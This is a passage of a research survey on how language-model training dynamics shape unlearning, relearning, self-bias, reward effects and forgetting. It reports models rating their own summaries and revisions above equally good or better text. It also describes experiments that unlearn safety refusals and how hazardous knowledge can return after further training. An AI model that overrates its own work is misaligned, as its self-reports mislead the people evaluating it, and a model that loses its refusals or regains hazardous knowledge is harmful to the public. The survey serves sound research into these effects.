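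The two-parameter model shows the effect. Suppose the forget set consists of the example w₁ + 2w₂ = 10, and two models answer 9 and 9.5. With the earlier learning rate of 0.1, each step of gradient ascent multiplies the error by 1.5. After ten steps, the errors have grown from −1 and −0.5 to about −57.7 and −28.8, and the gap between the two answers has grown from 0.5 to 28.8. The models' answers for w₁ + w₂, which isn't in the forget set, have also moved apart by about 17.

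If the two models differ by more than a certain amount, they can't both be close to the same retrained model. Under the theorem, gradient ascent always makes them differ by more than this amount eventually. This is a weak result by itself, because gradient ascent on a squared error also moves almost any single model away from any fixed target. The theorem doesn't establish whether a developer could safely stop after a few steps, so the experiments matter more.

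Yu and colleagues finetuned five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters in four stages: general instructions, TOFU author profiles, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They put the refusal stage first, second, third or last and kept the other stages in the same order, so all four versions of a model have the same unlearning target, a model retrained without the refusal stage. They then unlearned the refusals for one epoch. They did this to study the effect of training history, not to recommend removing refusals.

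The table shows how much the average log-probability of a set of refusal phrases fell. A negative number means that refusals became more likely.

| Position of the refusal stage | Llama 1B, gradient ascent | Llama 1B, NPO | Llama 8B, gradient ascent | Llama 8B, NPO | Qwen 14B, gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.9 | 1.9 | 14.9 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Second | 5.3 | 0.7 | 7.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
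| Third | 6.3 | 1.2 | 8.2 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Last | 0.2 | 0.05 | 2.9 | 0.7 | −0.9 |

Unlearning was slowest when it came right after the refusal stage, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. They mention one exception among the 15 combinations of model and method, but their table contains two, both with SimNPO. Side effects also varied with the order. After gradient ascent, the change in school mathematics accuracy ranged from a loss of 22.5 points to a gain of 5.9 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from a loss of 55.4 points to a gain of 1.8 for the smallest Qwen model.

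One simple explanation for the recency effect is that a model assigns higher probability to its refusals right after the refusal stage. Gradient ascent pushes a token with probability 0.99 only a tenth as hard as one with probability 0.90. Yu and colleagues suggest that data is harder to unlearn when a model has trained on it too thoroughly. But starting probability can't be the whole explanation, because they found pairs of models in both small Llama families that began with nearly identical predictions and diverged during unlearning.

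This qualifies Ren and Sutherland's account, in which the starting prediction largely determines what a negative gradient does. Two models with the same predictions have the same error term G and normalizing term A for a given prompt. If the same update affects them differently, their similarity terms K must differ (or the omitted higher-order terms must matter). K depends on what the model learned earlier and in which order, so the path explanation extends to training stages before the one under study.

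The order in which a model learns answers may also affect how thoroughly it forgets them. Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model two differently worded compliant answers and a refusal for each of 40 unsafe prompts, using all six possible orders. They then made the model unlearn one of the compliant answers. In the two orders where the model had learned that answer first, both compliant answers became less likely and ended up less likely than the refusal. In the other four, only the targeted answer became less likely. With one run per order, this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that older material may be easier to remove thoroughly.

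Yu and colleagues repeated the main experiment on the smallest Qwen model with four random seeds. The differences between orders were clear in the first few steps, and the spread between seeds then grew. Changing the learning rate and its schedule didn't remove the dependence on order. Yu and colleagues did not measure how far any model was from its retrained counterpart after unlearning. The experiments show that the four versions can't all match it, but one might come close enough for practical purposes.

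The result also leaves several options open. An unlearning method can use retained data, as most of the better ones do, and a developer who knows the training history could adapt the method to it. Developers can also plan for deletion during the original training, or use certified procedures that make stronger assumptions about the model or the available data. Yu and colleagues summarize the limit by saying that a method can have at most two of three properties: using only the forget set, ignoring the training history, and achieving retrain equivalence.

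### When forgotten material returns

Forgotten material often comes back after slight further training. Yu and colleagues list vulnerability to this relearning among the standard tests of unlearning, and in 2024 Hu and colleagues described how harmless text can trigger it. Lee and colleagues cite work in which material in the prompt brought knowledge back without any training. They also found a model that lost the wording of news articles but kept most of the facts. An unlearned model may therefore still store the material and only be less likely to express it.

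The influence decomposition suggests that a model can relearn forgotten text from related text. If only the last layer trains, the overlap between two prompts is the same in both directions, so when unlearning damages related knowledge, training on that knowledge can also restore what the model forgot. Relearning is faster from the forgotten text itself. In the three-token example, five steps of ordinary training raise the memorized token's probability from 0.0006 after unlearning to about 0.67, although removing it took 12 steps.

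Fast relearning doesn't prove that the information survived, since in that example the model would learn a new answer with the same starting probabilities just as fast. A fair test would give the unlearned model and a retrained model the same further training. If the unlearned model recovers facts that the retrained one doesn't acquire, it must have kept them. This comparison is easy on TOFU, where the retrained model is available, but impossible for most of what a large model learned in pretraining.

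Li and colleagues report that neither adversarial prompts nor linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations) could recover the knowledge their method removed. Neither test involves training the model further. Li and colleagues propose that companies that host their own models unlearn hazardous material after customers finetune a model and before anyone uses it. This would address relearning by customers, but the news experiments suggest that each additional round of unlearning can further reduce the model's general ability. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can train the model further.

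## Amplification of a model's own biases

Some training methods train a model on its own answers or use its ratings to choose which answers it trains on. Researchers use the term "self-bias" for two problems that can result. The model may rate its own text above equally good text by others. Its existing habits, such as favouring common words or long answers, may also grow stronger with each round of training on its own output. Either problem can occur without the other. Training on its own output can strengthen a model's habits even if it rates all text fairly, and a model that favours its own summaries won't change if nobody trains it on them.

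### Models that favour their own text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model summarize 2,000 news articles. They then showed each model two summaries of the same article, its own and one by another model or a person, and asked either which was better or which one the model had written. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%, so the researchers asked every question in both orders and averaged the probabilities.

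GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all favoured their own summaries, most strongly over summaries written by people. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Finetuning on pairs of summaries from 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. This finetuning only trained the models to identify authorship, but it also changed their preference for their own summaries. Across all the finetuned models, the relationship between recognition and preference was close to linear. Training on one news dataset had the same effect when the models were tested on the other.

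Panickssery and colleagues take this as initial evidence that models prefer their own text because they recognize it. They also checked whether finetuning had simply made the models better writers and found that it hadn't. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, evaluators gave the finetuned models' summaries an average of 0.46 against those of the original models. As a side effect of finetuning, the models from a few runs wrote summaries that contained only the characters "1" and "2", the two answers they had learned to give.

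That side effect suggests another explanation for the straight line. The questions about authorship and quality both present two summaries and require the answer "1" or "2", so the similarity term K between them is probably large. A model may have learned to choose its own summary from such a pair, whatever the question. The control experiments don't exclude this. In one, the researchers trained a model always to answer "1". Averaged over both orders, such a model scores exactly 0.5 on both recognition and preference, so it lies on the line automatically.

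A better control would train a model to pick the summary it did *not* write, which requires the same ability to tell the texts apart. If recognition drives preference, the model should still favour its own summary. If the model has instead learned a habit of choosing the text it was trained to pick, it should favour the other summary.

Swapping the labels that name each summary's source avoids the problem because it needs no training. When Panickssery and colleagues did this, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labeled with their own name, but only on one of the two datasets. Llama 2 showed no clear effect.

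None of this establishes that the preference is unfair, since a model's own summaries may be better. The researchers did not collect human ratings to check. Their indirect evidence is that two models' preference scores for their own text add up to more than 1. If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with a score of 0.7, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own with a score of 0.6, they can't both be applying the same standard of quality. They could still be applying different reasonable standards. For example, a model that values brevity will write short summaries and rate short summaries highly, even if it can't tell who wrote them.

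### Revisions that improve only in the model's own rating

Comparing a model's ratings with an outside measure of quality is a better test. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-bias as the average difference between the score a model gives its own text and the true score. The paper studies self-refinement, in which a model with fixed parameters criticizes its answer, rewrites it, and keeps the new version if it rates that version higher.

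In one test, three models translated from Yoruba to English, and a graduate student scored 50 of each model's translations before and after ten rounds. Scores ranged from −25 to 0, where 0 was a perfect translation.

| Model | Overrating before refinement | Overrating after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The models' ratings of the translations rose, but the human scores did not measurably improve. An automatic measure indicated that the text had become more fluent and easier to understand, which may partly explain the models' higher ratings.

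A model may overrate its own translations because it prefers its own style, or because it overlooks errors in any text. To test for a style preference, Xu and colleagues gave models 100 translations from a separate translation system. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated these translations. Each model then paraphrased them and overrated its paraphrases, even though their measured quality had fallen. This is fairly good evidence against the idea that models prefer their own wording only because it is better.

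The growth over ten rounds is weaker evidence of favouritism, because choosing by a noisy score tends to pick outputs that were overrated. Suppose 32 translations are equally good and a fair judge makes random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. The judge will overrate its top choice by about 6 points on average. Xu and colleagues saw this kind of increase when models chose the best of several translations by their own ratings. Llama 2's overrating grew from 8.8 points with one candidate to 20.9 with 32. Having an equally noisy outside judge choose instead would show how much of the growth was specific to a model's own text.

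All three models' translations improved over five rounds when the feedback came from a separate scoring model that could see a reference translation. Greater model size also helped, as the overrating levelled off after five rounds in the largest Llama 2 model (70 billion parameters) but kept growing in the two smaller ones.

The best-of-32 choice is also the first step of self-rewarding training, in which developers finetune a model on the answers it rated highest. Xu and colleagues measured the choice but did not finetune the model on the chosen answers. If a developer did, answers that the model had wrongly rated highest would become part of its training data.

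### Learning from the previous generation

Cognitive scientists have a theory of iterated learning, the process in which each learner's output becomes the next learner's data. They first used it to study how languages change as children learn them from adults. The simplest version assumes Bayesian learners, who start with a prior (a probability for each hypothesis before seeing data) and update it according to how well each hypothesis explains the data.

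Suppose a model can have one of two habits. With the long habit it gives a long answer 80% of the time, and with the short habit 20% of the time. Every new model starts with a prior of 0.6 for the long habit. It reads two answers from the previous generation, adopts a habit, and writes two answers for the next. Two long answers have a probability of 0.64 under the long habit and 0.04 under the short one, so after reading them the probability of the long habit is

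0.6 × 0.64 / (0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.04) = 0.96

After two short answers it is 0.09. One answer of each length is equally likely under both habits, so the probability stays at 0.6.

The result depends on how the learner uses these probabilities to select a habit. It can sample, adopting the long habit with the probability it calculated, or always adopt the most likely habit. The table shows the probability that each later generation has the long habit, starting from a model with the short one.

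| Generation | Learners who sample | Learners who pick the likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Limit | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that a chain of learners who sample their hypotheses converges to the learners' prior, whatever data it started with. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, point out that such a chain is a Gibbs sampler, a standard method that alternates between drawing data from a hypothesis and drawing a hypothesis from data. In the example, the balance point is 0.6, where 11.4% of chains switch from the long habit to the short one in each generation and 11.4% switch back.

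Learners that pick the most likely habit exaggerate the prior, turning 0.6 into 0.9, because they always resolve ambiguous evidence in favour of the habit with the higher prior. This happens only if the evidence is often ambiguous. If each generation saw only one answer, that answer would always outweigh the prior, so the learners would copy it and the long habit would settle at 0.5.

In both columns, the original model's short habit eventually loses all influence. More data per generation slows this loss. Chazelle and Wang show that training each learner slightly longer than the last can prevent it.

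Ren, Guo and colleagues applied the theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024). They argue that a model reading examples in its prompt behaves roughly like a Bayesian learner that picks the most likely hypothesis. They also argue that finetuning a model on its own answers has a similar effect, because it too makes those answers more likely. Their main theorem states that after enough generations the learners become certain of a hypothesis at a peak of the prior.

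The two-habit example shows that certainty needs further assumptions, because a model with the long habit still writes two short answers 4% of the time, and the next generation then switches back. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) also notes that neural networks in general, which include language models, are imperfect Bayesian learners. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting the direction of change than its end point.

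### Chains of language models, with and without filters

Their first experiment used a puzzle about which of five objects switch on a light. The model saw a few examples and proposed a rule marking each object as on, off or undetermined. It then wrote new examples that fitted its rule, and the next generation saw only those. The model learned only from its prompt. Over several generations, its probabilities concentrated on very few of the 243 possible rules. This happened faster at a low temperature, which makes the model choose likely tokens more often.

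To control the prior, Ren and colleagues renamed one object "screen" and added an irrelevant sentence to the prompt, such as an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. This made rules that marked the screen as off more likely from the start. When the examples gave only weak evidence, the chains converged on such a rule under five of six levels of bias. Stronger evidence slowed or prevented this convergence.

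Many self-training methods filter or rank the answers before the next round. In the theory, a filter removes hypotheses that fail some test, and the chain amplifies the prior among those that remain. Ren and colleagues tested this on the puzzle by having either the model itself or a separate program check each generation's rule against the eight original examples. The correct rule explained all eight examples and marked the screen as off, so the bias was helpful here. The table shows how often a chain ended with a rule that met both conditions.

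| Model | No check | Model checks its own rule | Program checks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, older version | 15% | 20% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5, newer version | 0% | 35% | 55% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30% | 15% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10% | not available | 30% |

Without a check, the final rules explained only five or six of the eight original examples, because errors built up along the chain. Checking the rules with a program improved the results for every model, but self-checking made Claude 3 Haiku's results worse. Both checks also reintroduced the original examples in each generation, so part of the benefit may come from restoring lost data.

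In another experiment, GPT-3.5 invented acronyms, such as "IL" for "infinite loop", using its own previous acronyms as examples. Models tend to produce common words, so Ren and colleagues expected acronyms that are also common words, which they called "easy", to dominate over time. The table shows the final share of easy acronyms for five starting shares.

| Examples passed on | 10% at start | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
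|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latest ones, unfiltered | 44% | 94% | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| A random selection | 91% | 60% | 96% | 89% | 83% |
| Only hard ones | 22% | 25% | 45% | 34% | 50% |
| Only easy ones | 76% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% |

Easy acronyms spread even with random selection, so using less data isn't enough to stop the drift. Passing on only hard acronyms limited the drift. Ren and colleagues write that this brought the share of easy acronyms below its starting level, but in these results that happened in only one of five cases.

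They also finetuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with on-policy DPO. In each round, another language model ranked the current model's answers by helpfulness, and training favoured the best answer over the worst. The answers became much longer than those from supervised finetuning or ordinary RLHF. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers limited this increase and kept most of the gain in helpfulness, but a very strict instruction reduced helpfulness as well as length.

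This experiment is closest to real training, but it's also the hardest to interpret as iterated learning. Language models often favour long answers when judging, so the extra length may have come from the ranking model's bias rather than the trained model's prior. Each round of DPO also continued from the latest parameters, whereas in the theory every generation starts from the same prior.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, followed the theory more closely. They finetuned Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters for ten generations, starting each generation from the same pretrained model and training it on 50,000 passages from the previous one. Word forms became steadily more regular, as the theory predicts for learners that favour simple patterns. But the correlation between how similar two sentences are in meaning and how similar they are in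 structure rose to a peak of 0.47 in the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth.

Guo and colleagues attribute that reversal to two pressures known from experiments on human language. Learning favours compact patterns, but only the need to communicate keeps those patterns expressive. The reversal would not be expected if one prior were simply getting stronger. Guo and colleagues tested their explanation by keeping 70% of the passages in each generation, chosen either at random or by a larger model's ratings of how well they conveyed information. Only selection by the larger model's ratings sustained the correlation.

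The sampling temperature could also produce part of the drift. Guo and colleagues normally used a temperature of 0.8, which raises the odds between any two options to the power 1.25. Suppose a model copies its training data perfectly and has no bias of its own. If it gives two phrasings probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, sampling at this temperature changes them to 0.62 and 0.38 in the next generation's training data. After ten generations, the more common phrasing has a probability of 0.98. A low temperature therefore makes a copying model behave somewhat like a learner that picks the most likely hypothesis.

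The harm may affect a model's opinions as well as its style. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, 2025) found that GPT-2's continuations of political sentences leaned further and further to the right. The bias kept growing even when countermeasures prevented model collapse, a general loss of quality, so readable and varied output doesn't show that a model's biases are stable.

### Random rewards that improve mathematics scores

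Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, with the reward acting as a filter. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that random rewards substantially improved a Qwen model's mathematics. This was unexpected because in GRPO, rewards unrelated to the answers raise and lower each token's probability equally on average, so they should be useless as a filter.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of unreliable rewards, reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. The gains also largely disappeared on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition.

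Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, GRPO's limit on changes to a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, GRPO stops pushing a token's probability up once it reaches 1.2 times its old value, and stops pushing it down once it reaches 0.8 times.

| Old probability | Upward pushes stop at | Downward pushes stop at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | never (1.02 is impossible) | 0.68 |
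| 0.02 | 0.024 | 0.016 |

For a likely token, the limit can block only updates that lower its probability. Random updates then no longer cancel out, and on average they make likely tokens more likely. The Qwen model already tended to reason in the style of computer code, which worked well for mathematics, so strengthening this tendency raised its score. A model with less useful habits would gain nothing.

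The main objection is that the model may have seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark it could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. This evidence doesn't rule out clipping as a cause. If the model remembers solutions but doesn't always produce them, training with clipping could make it produce them more often, in the same way that it could strengthen a style of reasoning.

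Chen and colleagues argued in 2025 that the bias from clipping is too small to account for the gains. They proposed that stronger models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. Formatting complicates all of these comparisons. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the Qwen mathematics models are very sensitive to the format of the prompt, which can considerably change their scores before training. If a model starts with a low score because it formats its answers wrongly, learning the right format will look like an improvement in mathematical ability.

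Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these explanations on newly generated arithmetic problems, which largely removes the concern that the model had memorized the test. They used OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released copies from many points in its training. The "early" copy came from the end of general pretraining. The "late" copy had trained on 5 billion more tokens from a mixture that included task-focused data. The researchers trained both copies on the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs of 500 updates each.

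| Source of the answers | Model in training | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early copy | Early copy | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Early copy | Late copy | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Late copy | Early copy | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Late copy | Late copy | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The late copy gained more in both comparisons. Both copies trained on the same wrong answers that were rewarded by chance, so the number of such answers can't explain the difference. The starting parameters must matter in some other way, as the influence decomposition suggests.

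These averages can hide large differences between runs. With answers from the early copy, the best run of the late copy gained 66.5 points, so the other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average. Random rewards seem to change each run in a different way, and a few runs happen to strengthen something useful. A developer who picks the best run by its test score is using correct answers to select it, even though the rewards were not based on them.

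Selection alone doesn't create the gains, however. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and trained a later copy of the model with 32 random seeds. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but never exceeded 23% when the whole prompt was random. The instruction contains no answers, but it prompts the model to write in its usual style for mathematics, which the updates can then strengthen.

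### Equal rewards and unequal odds

The optimum of the usual training objective does not explain why random rewards would help. If every answer has the same expected reward, the best policy under a KL penalty is the reference model, and without the penalty all policies are equally good. Any systematic change must therefore come from the training process, through clipping, chance or the starting parameters.

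With informative rewards, by contrast, the optimal policy can itself explain a loss of diversity. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025) attributes this loss to the training objective. The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty, so the ratio between the probabilities of two answers with equal rewards doesn't change. Suppose answers A and B earn a reward of 1 and answer C earns 0, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.01 and 0.89. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.909, B 0.091 and C almost nothing.

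The model now gives answer A nine times out of ten, although B is just as good. The objective has preserved the original 10 to 1 preference for A over B and removed the bad answers that used to take up most of the probability. To make A and B equally likely, the reward for B would have to be higher by β ln 10, or 0.23. If A's reward were instead only 0.1 higher than B's, the odds in favor of A would grow to 27 to 1. A different reward or a larger β could restore the diversity, but more training or a better optimizer would not.

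The path of training can further increase the odds of A over B. Suppose each answer has its own logit, the updates are very small, and there is no KL penalty. On average, an answer's logit changes in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Since A is ten times as likely as B, its logit at first rises ten times as fast. By the time C's probability has fallen to 0.01, A is about 250 times as likely as B. B's probability has dropped from 0.010 to 0.004, even though B always received the full reward.

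A KL penalty would eventually return the odds between two equally rewarded answers to 10 to 1, their value before training. The penalty has no effect at the start, because the model still matches the reference, so the more common answer first becomes even more likely relative to the other. The odds during training therefore can't be predicted from the optimum alone, and a developer who stops early may get a model that is less diverse than the optimum.

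Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, gives a path explanation based on the influence decomposition. The study splits K into a part that depends on the overlap of two hidden vectors and a part that depends on how the earlier layers change. The hidden vectors pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and 0.66 in a Qwen model with 3 billion.

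When the overlap is positive, the part of K that depends on it favours the sampled token in every context. If the model is rewarded for an answer that begins with "Sure", this part of the update raises "Sure" more than any other token, even after unrelated prompts. The model mostly samples tokens it already favoured, so Tomihari argues that rewarding them makes it more confident everywhere.

This argument is incomplete, because the pushes on sampled tokens cancel on average if every answer earns the same reward. Confidence rises on average only if rewards differ or a mechanism such as clipping stops the pushes from cancelling.

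In the experiments, the Pythia model's predictions for the first token of an answer became steadily more concentrated during GRPO, and its answers became more alike in meaning and style. Tomihari also compared the best of several sampled answers from the models before and after GRPO. The trained model's advantage shrank as the number of samples grew, so part of the improvement came from more often giving good answers that the earlier model could already produce.

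Both accounts predict these results, since the optimum also concentrates probability on answers with high rewards. Changing the order of training gives clearer evidence that the training path matters. When Tomihari trained the output layer alone before training the whole network, the reward rose faster than with standard GRPO, although the objective was the same. This shows that the path affects how fast the model learns, but it doesn't show that the path affects which of two good answers the model ends up favoring.

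Measuring that would require prompts with several answers that a program can verify as equally correct, such as different valid proofs or different names that fit a description. Researchers could record the relative odds of these answers throughout training and repeat the runs with several values of β. Constant odds would support the optimum account. If the odds rose early and then returned to their starting value in longer runs, the path of training would explain the extra loss of diversity in models whose training stopped sooner.

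## Forgotten skills and lost refusals

Finetuning a model on one task often makes it worse at others, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Forgetting is a good test of whether side effects depend on the path training takes or on the optimum it reaches, because researchers can train several models until they do equally well on the new task and then compare what each has lost.

### Output layers that distort features

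To reuse a pretrained network, developers usually give it a new output layer with random parameters, then train either the whole network (full finetuning) or only the new layer (linear probing). *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022), an early analysis of image classifiers, explains why full finetuning can do worse than linear probing on unfamiliar images.

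They study a two-layer linear model with output v · Bx, where B turns the input x into features and v is the output layer. The argument has three steps:

1. The gradient for B lies in the span of the training inputs, so training changes the features of those inputs and leaves the features of inputs orthogonal to them alone.
2. A random output layer starts far from the right values. While training corrects it, B changes too.
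3. The output layer ends up fitting the changed features, so it gives wrong answers for inputs that still have the old ones.

Suppose B starts at (1, 1), v starts at 0 and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The only training example is the input (1, 0) with target 2. With very small steps, training ends as follows.

| Method | v | B | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
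| Full finetuning | 1.25 | (1.60, 1) | 2 | 1.25 |

Both outputs should be 2. Early stopping wouldn't help, because v rises from 0 to 1.25 and never reaches 2. But if linear probing comes first, full finetuning has no error left to correct and B stays intact.

Full finetuning could have ended at the solution that linear probing found, since both solutions have zero loss. The example is also evidence against the rule "fit the new data with the smallest change", because full finetuning moved the parameters less than linear probing did (a distance of 1.39 versus 2) but gave the worse model.

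Kumar and colleagues prove that when the pretrained features are good and the output layer starts badly, full finetuning has some error outside the training span throughout training. Their proof that linear probing before full finetuning removes this error covers only perfect features. They test full finetuning, linear probing, and linear probing followed by full finetuning on image datasets with ten kinds of shift, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs and paintings.

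| Training | Accuracy on images like the training data | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full finetuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full finetuning beat linear probing on only two of the ten shifted sets, both of which closely resemble the training data. Even when the researchers used the shifted test images to choose the learning rate and stopping point, full finetuning averaged 61.3% and linear probing averaged 67.1%.

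Their measurements of the features fit the theory less closely. On a set of animal photographs, full finetuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The familiar features moved more, as the theory predicts, but its simplest case would leave the shifted features unchanged. Linear probing before full finetuning reduced both movements by a factor of more than 15, which is better evidence that the starting output layer matters.

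Language models usually keep their pretrained output layer during finetuning, so this mechanism seldom applies to them directly. Large early errors can still change layers that other tasks depend on, however. In his thesis, Ren analyses the same two-stage procedure and treats the length of the first stage as a way to control how far the features move. A longer first stage leaves smaller errors for the second, which correspond to the term G in the influence decomposition.

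### Equal gains with unequal forgetting

The choice between SFT and reinforcement learning makes a large difference to how much a language model forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use. For each task they trained dozens of models on the same prompts, some with SFT and some with GRPO (without a KL penalty), and measured how well each model still did on six general benchmarks.

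As the GRPO models improved on the new task, their general scores hardly changed. The SFT models reached similar scores on the new task only by losing general ability, most severely in mathematics. A robot-control model showed the same contrast. On the science task, the trade-off for SFT was no better in Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

Shenfeld and colleagues studied what determines forgetting by using a task small enough to train to completion. A network is given a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so for a 4 the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They first trained the network on this task and on recognizing clothes, then finetuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. One SFT run used the label 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit, while the reinforcement learning runs rewarded any correct answer.

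Forgetting closely followed KL(π₀‖π), the divergence of the finetuned model π from the starting model π₀, measured on the new task. On the digit task, a single curve fitted both SFT and reinforcement learning and accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of parameter change. In the language models, a similar curve accounted for 71%. Consistent with this, Kaplan and colleagues found that penalizing changes in predictions protects old facts better than penalizing changes in parameters.

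Suppose the starting network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.16 when shown a 4. A network that raises each of them to 0.20 is always right and has a divergence KL(π‖π₀) of ln 1.25, or 0.22. One that always answers 0 is also always right, but its divergence is ln 6.25, or 1.83.

Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the model's own answers and penalizes wrong ones, and either difference might keep the divergence small. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two by adding two methods to the science experiment. The method that rewarded the model's own correct answers without penalizing wrong ones behaved like GRPO, while the one that penalized wrong answers from an outside model behaved like SFT. This is good evidence that training on-policy was what mattered, although it comes from one task. It contradicts Lai and colleagues, who credited the negative examples in 2025.

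### Whether the path or the optimum explains it

The location of the optimum explains much of the forgetting under SFT. The SFT loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of its training answers, which here came from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for science. If those answers look very different from Qwen's own, the model with the lowest loss is far from the starting model, whatever route training takes.

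GRPO training stays close to the starting model because each update only reweights answers that the current model already gives. The optimum can't explain this, because without a KL penalty the objective gives the same score to every policy that is always correct, including ones very far from the start. This is an implicit bias in the sense of the first section, but it keeps the model's predictions close to the start, not necessarily its parameters.

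In the digit task, SFT on labels from a network trained by reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning itself. SFT on the correct labels with the smallest possible divergence caused even less forgetting. In these experiments, the training method seems to matter mainly because it selects a distribution of answers, which largely determines what the model forgets.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with rewards of 0 or 1, policy-gradient training converges to the correct policy with the smallest KL(π‖π₀). The proof restricts the set of policies that the network can represent and assumes that the model fits its correct samples almost perfectly before drawing new ones. Ordinary training takes small steps and need not reach this policy. In the earlier example with two equally good answers, A and B, such steps greatly increased A's lead over B, whereas the policy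 in the theorem would preserve their original odds. Even so, when the bad answer's probability has fallen to 0.01, the divergence is only 2.21, close to the minimum of 2.13. Using SFT to teach the model to give only answer B would produce a divergence of about 4.5.

The relationship between divergence and forgetting may hold only among runs on the same task. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with invented places, equal numbers of new facts caused very different amounts of forgetting, depending on the names. Unless the divergence on the new facts also differed greatly, the similarity term K must explain the difference in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanism linking a shift on the new task to the loss of old skills. In the digit task, they did find that updates with a larger KL change tended to point more in the direction that worsens clothing recognition.

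### Longer pretraining and more fragile skills

A model's earlier training also affects how much it forgets. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) finetuned copies of OLMo-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. Before finetuning, the copies with more pretraining were always better. After instruction training, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did more than 2% worse on several benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about as well as one pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

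The copies came from a single run, so they also differed in the learning rate at which their pretraining stopped. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models with 15 to 90 million parameters, lowering the learning rate to zero each time. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The noise damaged predictions of ordinary text more in models that had been pretrained longer. Beyond some point, this damage grew faster than pretraining improved the model. For example, if more pretraining lowers the loss by 0.05 but increases the damage from noise by 0.08, the noisy model's loss rises by 0.03.

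Finetuning at a fixed learning rate followed the same pattern, and the turning point came earlier at higher learning rates. This comparison is harder to interpret because the same learning rate can move two models by different distances, a problem the noise experiment doesn't have. Noise also has no objective, so the increase in damage can't come from the finetuning optimum and must come from the starting parameters. This result suggests that the slopes J, which describe how much predictions change when the parameters change, grow during pretraining. If so, a single finetuning step would affect other prompts more, because the similarity term K is built from these slopes.

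The decline after finetuning may mainly affect small models pretrained on a great deal of data. OLMo models with 7 billion parameters did not show it after up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. Springer and colleagues expect larger models to need more pretraining, or larger finetuning updates, before it appears. Smaller updates reduce the damage but can also limit what the model learns.

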